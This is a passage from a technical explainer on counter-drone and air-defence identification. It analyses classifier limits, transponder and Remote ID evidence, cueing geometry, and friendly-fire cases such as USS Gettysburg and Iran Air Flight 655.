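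Denmark has since reviewed its own cases, with mixed results. Poulsen (2026) reports in *Politiet fortryder formulering om droner* that, after a nine-month investigation, Copenhagen police could neither confirm nor rule out that unknown drones had flown over the city's airport on 22 September 2025. Over the following two weeks, Danish military units made about 200 reports of objects in the air. The military reviewed these reports and concluded from technical data and soldiers' accounts that several of the objects were drones, according to B.T.'s *Rapport giver ikke svar på hvor droner over Danmark kom fra* (2026). The review also found that soldiers who had fired small arms after seeing something in the air over a training area had not shot at a crewed aircraft.

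In October 2026, the Danish military published a revised report on an incident at Skrydstrup air base and admitted that its account might have been mistaken, according to Euronews' *Danish military admits flaws in report about 2025 drone incursions* (2026).

These reviews show how hard it is to classify an object afterwards without good recordings, not that most of the sightings were false. An earlier review of more than 200 European drone incidents, in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, found signs of a working detection system in only 5 per cent of them. In the other cases, investigators may have had only witnesses' accounts, and witnesses cannot easily judge the distance of an object in the sky. An airliner with a 36 m wingspan looks as wide from 10 km away as a 36 cm drone does from 100 m. Several people watching the same distant light can all make the same mistake, so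 their reports are not independent evidence.

### Objects outside the training classes

A network with only two outputs, bird and drone, has to divide its score between them even when the object is neither. Balloons, kites and new types of drone create this problem, and defenders near El Paso, Texas, have already mistaken a balloon for a drone.

Luo and colleagues tested how their network handled new types of object by training it on only some of the simulated objects. The table shows how often it then correctly labelled four drones as drones.

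| Object | Trained on two quadcopters and two birds | Trained on three drones and three birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ehang eVTOL (eight rotors) | 4% | 99.7% (in training) |
| Six-rotor drone | 67% | 99% (in training) |
| DJI Avata | 99.6% | 88% |
| DJI Mini 2 | 99.9% (in training) | 96% |

The first network classified the Ehang as a bird 95.5 per cent of the time. The Ehang is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, and some eVTOLs are built to carry people. The Ehang is far larger than any bird in the simulation, but the network was not trained on any large aircraft with many rotors.

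Training on the Ehang and the six-rotor drone fixed both errors. However, the second training set left out the Mini 2, and the network became worse at recognising it and the Avata, another small quadcopter. Improving results on one type can therefore worsen them on another, so developers need to retest the old types after adding new ones.

Whether a label is correct also depends on how developers define the classes. Luo and colleagues count the Ehang, which can carry passengers, as a drone. If a defence system used the same definition, it could correctly label an aircraft a "drone" while people were on board. A separate class for aircraft that may carry people would distinguish them from other drones.

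SAPIENT users can add a "balloon" class at any time, but a classifier cannot recognise balloons until its developers have trained it on them. Developers can also train a general "other" class, though it will cover only the kinds of object they thought to include.

Alternatively, engineers can let the system label an object "unknown". The simplest way is to do this whenever the highest class score falls below a threshold, such as 0.9. This catches objects that resemble two classes equally, but it misses unfamiliar objects to which the network gives a high score. Temperature scaling does not reliably fix this, because engineers set the correction using familiar objects. A second method compares the network's internal numbers for an object with those for the training examples, and labels the object "unknown" if no example is close. This can catch some confident errors, but it fails if the network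 reduces a balloon to nearly the same numbers as a bird.

The main objection to an "unknown" label is the extra work. If the system labelled 5 per cent of 1,001 objects unknown, an operator would have about 50 to check. At 15 seconds each, the checks would occupy one camera for more than 12 minutes. Operators under that pressure might start to treat every unknown object as harmless, or every one as a threat.

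An "unknown" label is still useful because it shows the next program and the operator that the classification is uncertain. If the classifier has to choose between "bird" and "drone", it will put a balloon in one of those classes, and later software won't be prompted to check it again. Developers can limit the workload by having the camera check only the unknown objects that approach the protected area. If ten of the 50 approach, the checks take two and a half minutes of camera time. Even that is too long if all ten arrive together, so the system also needs a rule for which to check first.

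## Identification: deciding whether an object is friendly or hostile

After classification, an operator can be certain that an object is a drone without knowing whose it is. Identification establishes this, and so determines whether the operator treats the object as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown.

The intent behind a drone is a separate question because it depends on the person who flies or programs it. Mexican drug cartels use drones to carry drugs across the US border and to watch Border Patrol officers, according to Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). A defender who correctly identifies a drone as a cartel's still does not know whether it is about to harm anyone.

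### Two laser shots near El Paso

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas. The Federal Aviation Administration announced a ten-day closure of the city's airspace but lifted it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a Mexican cartel's drone and said the threat had been "neutralized". But Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that CBP believed it was shooting at a cartel drone, but that the object now appeared to be a party balloon.

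Several other outlets also reported a balloon, according to *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use* (Altman, 2026), but Michigan Public reported that the laser did not hit a target, which may mean only that it hit no drone. A later announcement also fits poorly with Duffy's version. In August 2026, US Northern Command described a new operation as the first high-energy laser strike on cartel-linked drones (Llanos, 2026, *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down 'Cartel-Linked' Drones*). That description would be wrong if the February target had been a cartel drone, unless the command was counting only shots by the military.

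On 26 February, three senior Democrats in Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down one of CBP's own drones. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) places the incident near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The Pentagon, CBP and the aviation agency confirmed in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, but did not say who owned it.

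| | Early February | Late February |
|---|---|---|
| Reported target | Party balloon | CBP drone |
| Error, if the reports are right | Wrong class | Right class, wrong owner |
| Source for the error | Unnamed officials | Named members of Congress, after an official notification |
| Government's public account | A cartel drone entered US airspace | The military acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone |

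A sharper camera might have prevented the shot at the balloon, but it would have helped less with the CBP drone, because cartels and border agencies can fly similar models. The laser's operators needed information from the drone's owner. Altman reports that Pentagon guidance announced in January had already allowed the military to share drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP. However, permission to share tracks does not ensure that another agency can see a drone's position.

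CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports that by early September, the military credited its border laser with destroying 11 drones in less than two weeks. This count does not measure how well operators identify drones, since destroying the CBP drone would also have raised it by one.

### Coded transponder replies

Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by challenge and reply. An interrogator on a ship, aircraft or missile battery transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The newest Western version, Mode 5, encrypts both messages with secret keys, so an enemy who records a reply cannot simply replay it later.

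A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft pass for each hostile one, friendly aircraft reply 95 per cent of the time, and an enemy manages to fake a reply once in a thousand attempts. The odds that an aircraft that replies is friendly are then

(20 × 0.95) / 0.001 = 19,000 to 1

The software must still attach the reply to the right track. If two aircraft fly close together and only one replies, a matching error could label a hostile aircraft friendly and leave the friendly one unknown.

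An identification friend or foe (IFF) system cannot identify a foe, because an enemy aircraft, an airliner and a friendly jet with a broken transponder all fail to give a valid reply. Most small drones carry no military transponder, so IFF does little to distinguish a unit's own quadcopters from the enemy's.

### Civil transponders and Remote ID

Airliners carry transponders that answer air-traffic radar with a four-digit code and an altitude. Most also use a system called ADS-B to broadcast an identifier and their satellite-derived position about once a second. These signals are unencrypted, so anyone with the right equipment can receive or imitate them. A defender can check a broadcast against radar. If an aircraft reports climbing through 2,000 m and the radar measures an object there with the same speed and heading, the broadcast is much less likely to be false.

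Remote ID is a similar requirement for drones. Under US rules, most registered drones must broadcast an identifier, their position and the location of the operator or take-off point, usually by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The signals are weak, which limits how early a receiver can detect them. If it picks up a drone 1 km away that is flying towards it at 20 m/s, the drone arrives 50 seconds later.

A Remote ID broadcast can lead police to the operator and helps to rule out harmless flights. It is weaker evidence than an encrypted reply, because the identifier shows at most who registered the drone, and a hostile operator may fly a registered one. The lack of a broadcast is even weaker evidence, because US rules exempt recreational drones under 250 g, and other owners may have faulty equipment or not comply. The United States has more than 1.7 million registered drones, according to the Department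 of Homeland Security, so even a small failure rate leaves many harmless drones that do not broadcast.

### Flight plans and safe corridors

Defenders can also identify an aircraft by where and when it flies. Air commanders reserve corridors for friendly aircraft at set heights and times, and crews treat an aircraft that follows the plan as probably friendly. This works even if the aircraft carries no transponder.

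Identifying aircraft by their planned routes and times works only if everyone has the current plan. A jet flying at 250 m/s that leaves six minutes late is 90 km behind its expected position. If its controllers know about the delay but a missile battery's crew does not, the flight will look unexplained to the crew. An enemy aircraft that enters a corridor at the right time also gains some of the trust that defenders give their own side.

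### Behaviour and hostile intent

The remaining evidence is an object's speed, height, heading and response to warnings. US rules of engagement distinguish a hostile act (an attack) from hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that a pilot usually interrogates the other aircraft's transponder first and, if there is no friendly reply, moves in to identify it by eye. The former pilot said that an aircraft that is "just flying" is not a legitimate target, even if its transponder is off.

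An object's behaviour often doesn't show whether it is hostile. A fighter returning to an aircraft carrier flies towards the ships and descends, and so does an anti-ship missile. A drone circling a base may belong to a hobbyist who is filming or an attacker who is choosing a target. Radio warnings help with a piloted aircraft, but a drone following a programmed route does not respond to them, whoever owns it.

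Location has similar limits. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 m of the southern US border in the last six months of 2024, or almost 150 a day. The January 2026 guidance also lets base commanders act against drones beyond the fence. That gives them more time, but it means they must assess more harmless drones.

### Why no reply is weak evidence

A missing reply is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile when friendly aircraft rarely fail to answer. This example again assumes 20 friendly aircraft for each hostile one and, for simplicity, that no hostile aircraft ever replies.

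| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent friendly aircraft for each hostile one | Probability that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 100% (broken interrogator) | 20 | 5% |

In the last row, the probability is the same as before the challenge. A crew whose interrogator has failed learns nothing from silence, but they may treat it as strong evidence if they think the interrogator is working. The operator who shot down Flight 752 also acted after getting no reply, in that case from a coordination centre.

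Civil traffic further weakens silence as evidence of hostility, because airliners cannot answer an encrypted military challenge. If ten airliners also pass for each hostile aircraft, and 5 per cent of friendly military aircraft fail to reply, only one of the 12 silent aircraft is hostile. The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile falls from 50 per cent to about 8. The same base-rate problem affects bird and drone classifiers, but here an error could lead to the shooting down of an airliner full of passengers.

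### How rules turn "unknown" into "hostile"

Military displays usually sort tracks into more categories than friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown. NATO forces also use "pending" for a track that nobody has assessed, "assumed friend" for a probable friend and "suspect" for a probable enemy. An operator or program changes a track's label according to criteria that commanders set in advance.

Commanders also decide which labels make an object a permitted target. Under an order called "weapons tight", crews may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. An unknown aircraft can therefore become a permitted target when the order changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

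Rules that combine several criteria look safer than they are if the criteria can fail together. Suppose a ship's software labels a track hostile when the aircraft gives no coded reply, does not report its position over the military data network, and is flying towards the ship. If a friendly jet meets these conditions 5, 5 and 20 per cent of the time, and they are independent, it meets all three with probability

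0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005

or once in 2,000 flights. If the ship's IFF and network equipment have both failed, every friendly jet meets two of the conditions, and the figure rises to one in five. When the jets are returning to a carrier beside the ship, it approaches one in one.

Software can reduce this risk by recording why a condition is true. "No reply to a working interrogator" and "no working interrogator" should be different values, and only the first should count towards a hostile label.

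### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people.

Early reports conflicted on why US forces did not stop the drone that killed US troops in Jordan. A day after the attack, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported preliminary accounts that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. The following week, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reported an initial military assessment that US forces had probably never detected it, perhaps because it flew low.

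The Army's later investigation does not fully support either account. Stars and Stripes (2025) published a Washington Post report based on the released parts of the file:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 04:00 | The base receives a warning that militias have discussed a drone attack |
| 05:30 | The watch team follows a US drone as it finishes a surveillance flight |
| 05:31 | An unknown object appears on the screen, approaching from the south |
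| 05:35 | The attack drone explodes in the living quarters |

The team and its surveillance camera were following the friendly drone as it came in to land. Investigators blamed the operations centre for a "failure to interrogate or assess" the unknown object. On this account, the crew were distracted by the friendly drone and nobody identified the attacker, rather than anyone mistaking it for friendly. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the landing.

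The crew, however, told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of those objects was the attacking drone, the mistake was partly a classification error. The base's radars did not classify objects, and the Army had refused a request for a radar better able to detect drones. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report.

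The crew had about four minutes, far more than the 45 seconds in the earlier worked example, so lack of time does not explain the failure. Investigators also pointed to exhaustion, poor training and confusion about who could make decisions. An enlisted leader ran the night shift without an officer, and the crew did not feel "fully empowered" to act.

The base had been refused a system that could shoot drones down and had only electronic countermeasures, so a correct identification might not have stopped the attack. It could still have prompted an order to take cover. Protective measures like this require much less certainty than a shot does, and classifying an object as "unknown" can be enough to justify them. If the crew had put the chance of an attack at only 5 per cent, sounding the alarm would probably have woken 350 people for nothing, but the warning about drones that same night would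 have justified the disruption.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit the leading jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area.

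Navy investigators found problems with most of the means of identification available to the cruiser.

| Means | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Coded replies | The IFF system failed intermittently, and the watch team did not know |
| Positions reported over the data network | The network, Link 16, had repeated outages, including one of about three hours that evening |
| Flight plan | Not every unit received the air-defence plan, and commanders gave some of the strike jets new tasks |
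| Knowledge of who was airborne | Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing old IFF replies that stayed on the display and replies that did not match tracks from the Navy's shared radar network. The second fault is an association error, so an aircraft whose transponder answered correctly could still appear as unknown.

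A shift change made this worse. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. Investigators attributed the error partly to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The operators' situation matched the broken-interrogator row in the table above, but they had reason to think it matched one of the other rows.

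The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew had little practice with the carrier's aircraft, as the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shots.

The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available on board. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although someone had already called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

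The Navy's public explanation attributes the incident more to people than to equipment. The incident summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates challenging a mistake. It does not mention the IFF faults. But a senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem had affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers.

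Both explanations are needed. Training might have led the crew to question the "unknown" labels, but the software fault would still have produced them on other ships. Correcting the software removes one cause, but crews remain just as likely to trust another faulty display.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and the reported shooter was a pilot. That makes the incident a useful test of whether automation is to blame for friendly fire, as critics have often argued, particularly since Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

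US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the three jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The command did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or the air.

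The claim that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets comes from three unnamed people who described initial reports to The Wall Street Journal, according to a War Zone article. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Damage to the tail of one jet is consistent with a heat-seeking missile fired from behind, but does not show who fired it.

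Later reports have not settled the matter. In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) covers their claim and describes the report of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 as uncorroborated. The pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit, although Central Command had also mentioned Iranian aircraft. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses. That supports the official description of the incident but not any particular account of who fired.

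The Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack. A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and Army investigators later concluded that it had evaded the defences, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). An air force that has just failed to stop one attacker may be quicker to fire at the next unknown aircraft.

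It is harder to explain why nobody recognised the F-15Es. Both types of fighter carry IFF equipment (The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026). The US jets' transponders may have been off, or the Kuwaiti fighter's interrogator may have failed. In either case, the next step in the former US pilot's sequence is a visual check, and an F-15E does not look much like an Iranian aircraft.

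If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot chose the targets and fired, and could have flown closer to look, which the crew of a ship or missile battery cannot do. Serious identification errors can therefore happen without an automated decision to fire. Having a person decide is not a sufficient safeguard, because the pilot may have made the same mistaken assumption before each launch.

Automation may still have contributed to the error in this case. A pilot relies on software to display radar tracks and IFF replies, and a ground controller may have passed on a wrong label. People also decided to fire on the Gettysburg, but after faulty equipment had helped make friendly jets look unknown. To learn whether automation increases the rate of such errors, investigators would need to know how many aircraft people and software each identify correctly under similar conditions. They would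 also need to count mistaken identifications separately from losses, because three jets lost to one pilot may reflect only one mistaken identification.

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary findings in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The quoted phrase does not show whether a person, a sensor or a shared track introduced the error.

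An automatic block might prevent these losses by stopping a weapon from firing at any track with a valid friendly reply unless the operator deliberately overrides it. That might have saved the F-15Es if their transponders were on and the shooter's equipment was working. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18 over the Red Sea, because the cruiser's IFF system was not reliably attaching replies to tracks. A block that also applied whenever the interrogator had failed would cover that case, but it could leave a ship unable to fire at a real missile until someone overrode the block.

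## Target handover: passing an object to another sensor, operator or weapon

Handover means passing responsibility for an object to another sensor, operator or weapon. In practice the word covers three different operations.

In cueing, one sensor sends another a location to search. In a transfer of responsibility, one operator or unit takes over managing a track from another. In the last operation, the defenders launch an interceptor towards the target's expected position, and its seeker, a small sensor in the nose, then has to find the target for itself.

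| Information | Cue to a sensor | Transfer between operators or units | Handover to an interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and uncertainty | Needed to point the sensor and decide how widely to search | Usually already on the shared track | Needed to bring the seeker close enough |
| Time of measurement | Needed to correct for movement | Needed to judge how old the track is | Needed, with updates in flight if there is a link |
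| Class and identity | Helps to check what the sensor finds | Needed, along with the evidence for them | A seeker may check class but can rarely check identity |
| Permission to fire | Not part of a cue | The sender must state whether it still applies | Settled before launch, unless a link allows an abort |

Each operation can lose information. If a cue leaves out the uncertainty in the target's position, the receiver can't tell how widely to search. A transfer may pass on a label without the reasons for it. It may also omit a warning about faulty equipment, as happened at the shift change on the USS Gettysburg. An interceptor's seeker steers towards a shape, a heat source or a radar echo, and none of these identifies the drone that crossed the fence.

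### The geometry of a cue

Suppose a radar cues a camera to a drone 3 km away. The camera has a square field of view 1 degree wide, so on each side of its centre it covers

3,000 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 26 m

and the same distance above and below. If the cue has a random error of 30 m (one standard deviation) on each of these two axes, the drone is within the width of the picture 62 per cent of the time and within its height 62 per cent of the time. It is in view only when both are true, which happens 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 38 per cent of the time. With an error of 10 m, the figure is 98 per cent.

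Zooming out to 3 degrees would also raise the chance to 98 per cent with the 30 m cue. But in an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 35 cm drone would shrink from about 13 pixels to 4, which may be too few to tell it from a bird. The camera could instead search the same area in nine narrow views. At one second per view, that takes up to nine seconds, long enough for a drone at 50 m/s to fly 450 m.

An error in distance hardly matters if the camera stands beside the radar, because the direction to the drone stays the same. If the camera views the drone from the side, the same error moves the drone across the picture. Misalignment is worse, because a 1-degree difference between the radar's and camera's north references puts the cue 52 m off at 3 km, and even the 10 m cue then almost always misses.

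Delay has a similar effect, because the drone keeps moving after the radar measures its position. The table is for a drone flying across the camera's view, with the camera pointed at the measured position.

| Random error of the cue | Movement since the measurement | Chance that the drone is in view |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | None | 38% |
| 10 m | None | 98% |
| 10 m | 20 m (one second at 20 m/s) | 73% |
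| 10 m | 50 m (one second at 50 m/s) | Under 1% |

If the message includes the drone's velocity and the time of the measurement, the receiver can correct for most of the drone's movement since the measurement. A one-second delay then adds only about 3 m of error if the velocity is off by 3 m/s. This correction assumes that the sender's and receiver's clocks agree and that the drone does not turn during the delay.

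### Why a weapon needs better data than a display

An alarm can work with poor data. If a display shows a drone flying at 50 m/s as 300 m farther away than it is, people have six seconds less to take cover than they expect, but they still know that it is coming and roughly from where. An error of 300 m across the line of sight would make the camera described above useless. For a gun that fires ordinary bullets, the error can be no larger than the drone itself.

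Engineers call data "fire-control quality" when it is accurate, prompt and frequent enough to guide a weapon to its target. The standard depends on the weapon. An interceptor with a seeker can tolerate a larger error than a gun, because it only has to get close enough for the seeker to find the target.

The update rate matters because software has to predict where the drone is between reports. If the drone starts to turn with an acceleration a, after time t it is about ½at² from the predicted position. For an acceleration of 5 m/s², about half that of gravity, the errors are:

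| Time between updates | Largest error from the turn |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 40 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 cm |

A radar that updates every four seconds is fast enough for a warning display but too slow to aim a gun. Faster updates reduce the aiming error but do not eliminate it, because a drone that turns during a bullet's one-second flight still ends up 2.5 m from the aim point. Unlike a bullet, an interceptor can correct its course in flight, using its seeker or updates from the ground.

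### British trials of automatic cueing

A British trial used a system built on the SAPIENT standard to test automatic cueing against real drones. The testers flew a range of drones along various attack paths while radar and camera modules monitored them. Software from the company Cubica fused the sensor reports, predicted each drone's position in three dimensions and pointed narrow-view cameras at that position without operator input. The operator could see tracks and alerts on a map, along with snapshots and live video.

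The developers designed the path prediction to support target hand-off as well as cueing. But the automatic chain in the trial ended with a camera view of the drone, so its success is not evidence that the data was good enough to guide a weapon. The testers also used simulated sensors, alone and mixed with real ones. A simulated radar has only the errors its designers gave it, so those runs are a weaker test of misalignment and clock errors.

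Earlier SAPIENT trials involved protecting a site from intruders on the ground. According to sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026), cameras used pedestrian-detection methods from driver-assistance systems to lock onto people and follow them without a joystick. In a simulated attack from several sides, the software tracked crawling intruders, running people and a parked van at the same time. Cueing was easier than with drones, because someone running at 5 m/s moves only 5 m during a one-second delay.

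### Finding the wrong object

A camera that finds an object near the cue may have found the wrong one. In the earlier example, the 30 m cue leaves the drone out of view 62 per cent of the time. Suppose a bird is also in view 10 per cent of the time. The camera then sees the drone, with or without a bird, in 38 per cent of attempts and only a bird in about 6 per cent. Of the attempts that find anything, 14 per cent find only a bird. With the 10 m cue, that share falls to 0.2 per cent.

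When two objects are in view, the receiver has to choose between them. Suppose an interceptor's seeker picks whichever object is closer to the target's predicted position, and a friendly drone is flying 30 m from the hostile one. The seeker picks the friendly drone if the prediction is off by more than 15 m in that drone's direction.

| Error of the predicted position | Chance of choosing the friendly drone |
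|---|---|
| 20 m | 23% |
| 10 m | 7% |
| 5 m | 0.1% |

Like a tracker, a seeker can use a gate to ignore objects far from the predicted position. A gate with a radius of two standard deviations excludes the intended drone 14 per cent of the time. A radius of three standard deviations excludes it only 1 per cent of the time but covers more than twice the area, so a bird or friendly drone is more likely to be inside.

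A better check is for the receiver to send back its own measurements of the object it has found, so the sender can compare the position, speed and heading with the original track. A bird, for example, may be in the right direction but cross the picture at the wrong speed.

These checks are harder after launch. An interceptor with a video link can send a picture to its operator, who can abort the attack. Without a link, nobody can correct the seeker's choice, so the defenders have to check for other aircraft near the target's path before they fire.

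### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing until the missiles hit it.

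American and British warships in the region shared tracks over a data link called Link 11, and each track had a four-digit number so that different crews could refer to the same aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what happened to the airliner's track number. Distances below are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

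| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off, and the Vincennes reports it as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131; the cruiser's computer matches the reports, adopts 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 06:50 | An operator on the cruiser reports a military transponder code, and the crew label the track an F-14 |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS Manchester joins the link and reports a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman as 4474 |
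| 06:52 | An operator on the cruiser selects track 4474 for five seconds; 40 seconds later, the system drops that track |
| 06:53:45 | The airliner is about 15 miles away and above 11,000 feet; reports that it is descending follow |
| 06:54:05 | Captain Will Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The F-14 label probably came from an outdated cue. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and the equipment checked for transponder replies from that area. The area did not move with the aircraft, and the operator left it there for almost 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code that led to the label, and that unusual radio conditions that day could have carried it to the ship. They recommended making the area checked for replies follow the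 selected track.

The renumbering may explain some of the confusion about altitude. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives Rogers's account from interviews in 1991 and 1992. Aegis had changed the airliner's number automatically without alerting the operators. Rogers recalled asking, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone typed in the old number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and answered that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and descending at 459 knots. According to Rogers, this described an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away.

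The recorded data supports parts of this account. When the operator selected 4474 at 06:52, the system showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. One crew member remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but it was at 8,400 feet. Two others remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385.

Dotterway also compared 18 remembered altitudes with the recorded ones and concluded that the crew had been reading data from two aircraft. This statistical argument is weaker because the analysis removed the recollections that roughly matched the airliner before finding a strong downward trend in the rest. The airliner was high by the end, so the removal left mostly low altitudes from the final minutes, which helped to create that trend.

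The crew's memories may not be independent either. On the day of the attack, the Vincennes sent a report that put the target at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Investigators began interviews three days later, and several people repeated one or both figures.

The US Department of Defense report offers other explanations for the supposed descent. The main source was a petty officer who called out updates as the aircraft approached, and who may have misread the console or given only distances, which others took for altitudes. "Eleven, ten, nine" would sound like a descent from 11,000 feet. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the expected attack. The investigators also traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

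The investigators concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out Rogers's account, which depends on the reuse of 4474. In the history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, presents the mix-up over 4474 as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper, presents it only as one possible explanation.

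The timing suggests that the reused number can explain only part of the crew's mistake. The crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14 before the Manchester reported another aircraft as 4474. The wrong answer could have first led the crew to believe that the aircraft was descending at about 20 miles. But the system dropped the A-6's track by about 06:53:45, just before the repeated reports of a descent, so those reports probably had another cause. Rogers also described the track numbers as only part of the explanation.

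If the operator had included the distance in the answer, Rogers would have heard "110 miles" for an aircraft that was supposed to be 20 miles away, which could have exposed the mix-up. An alert when the track number changed, or a delay before another ship could reuse it, would also have helped.

Other information failed to reach Rogers in a useful form. An operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens Rogers used, which could not display live altitude. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the F-14 tag remained. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass this on because the Vincennes was assumed to have a better picture.

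Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, given the other signs of danger and the short time left. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been the only source of information.

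The handover from ship to missile worked as designed. The cruiser's radar supplied an accurate track, one of its illuminators lit up the aircraft with radio waves to guide the missiles, and both missiles hit the aircraft the crew had chosen. A check comparing the missiles' target with the ship's track would have found no error, because the only mistake was in how the aircraft had been classified.

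## Weapon assignment: choosing what to fire at which target

The Vincennes fired its missiles at a single aircraft. When ten drones arrive together, defenders also have to decide which to stop first and which effector to use on each. Software usually ranks the tracks by how dangerous they appear, then pairs them with effectors.

### Ranking the threats

*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of air-defence software, divides threat into capability and intent. Capability is the damage an aircraft could do, which depends on its weapons and its distance from what the defenders are protecting. Intent is harder to assess, because software has to infer it from the aircraft's behaviour and signs such as fire-control radar emissions.

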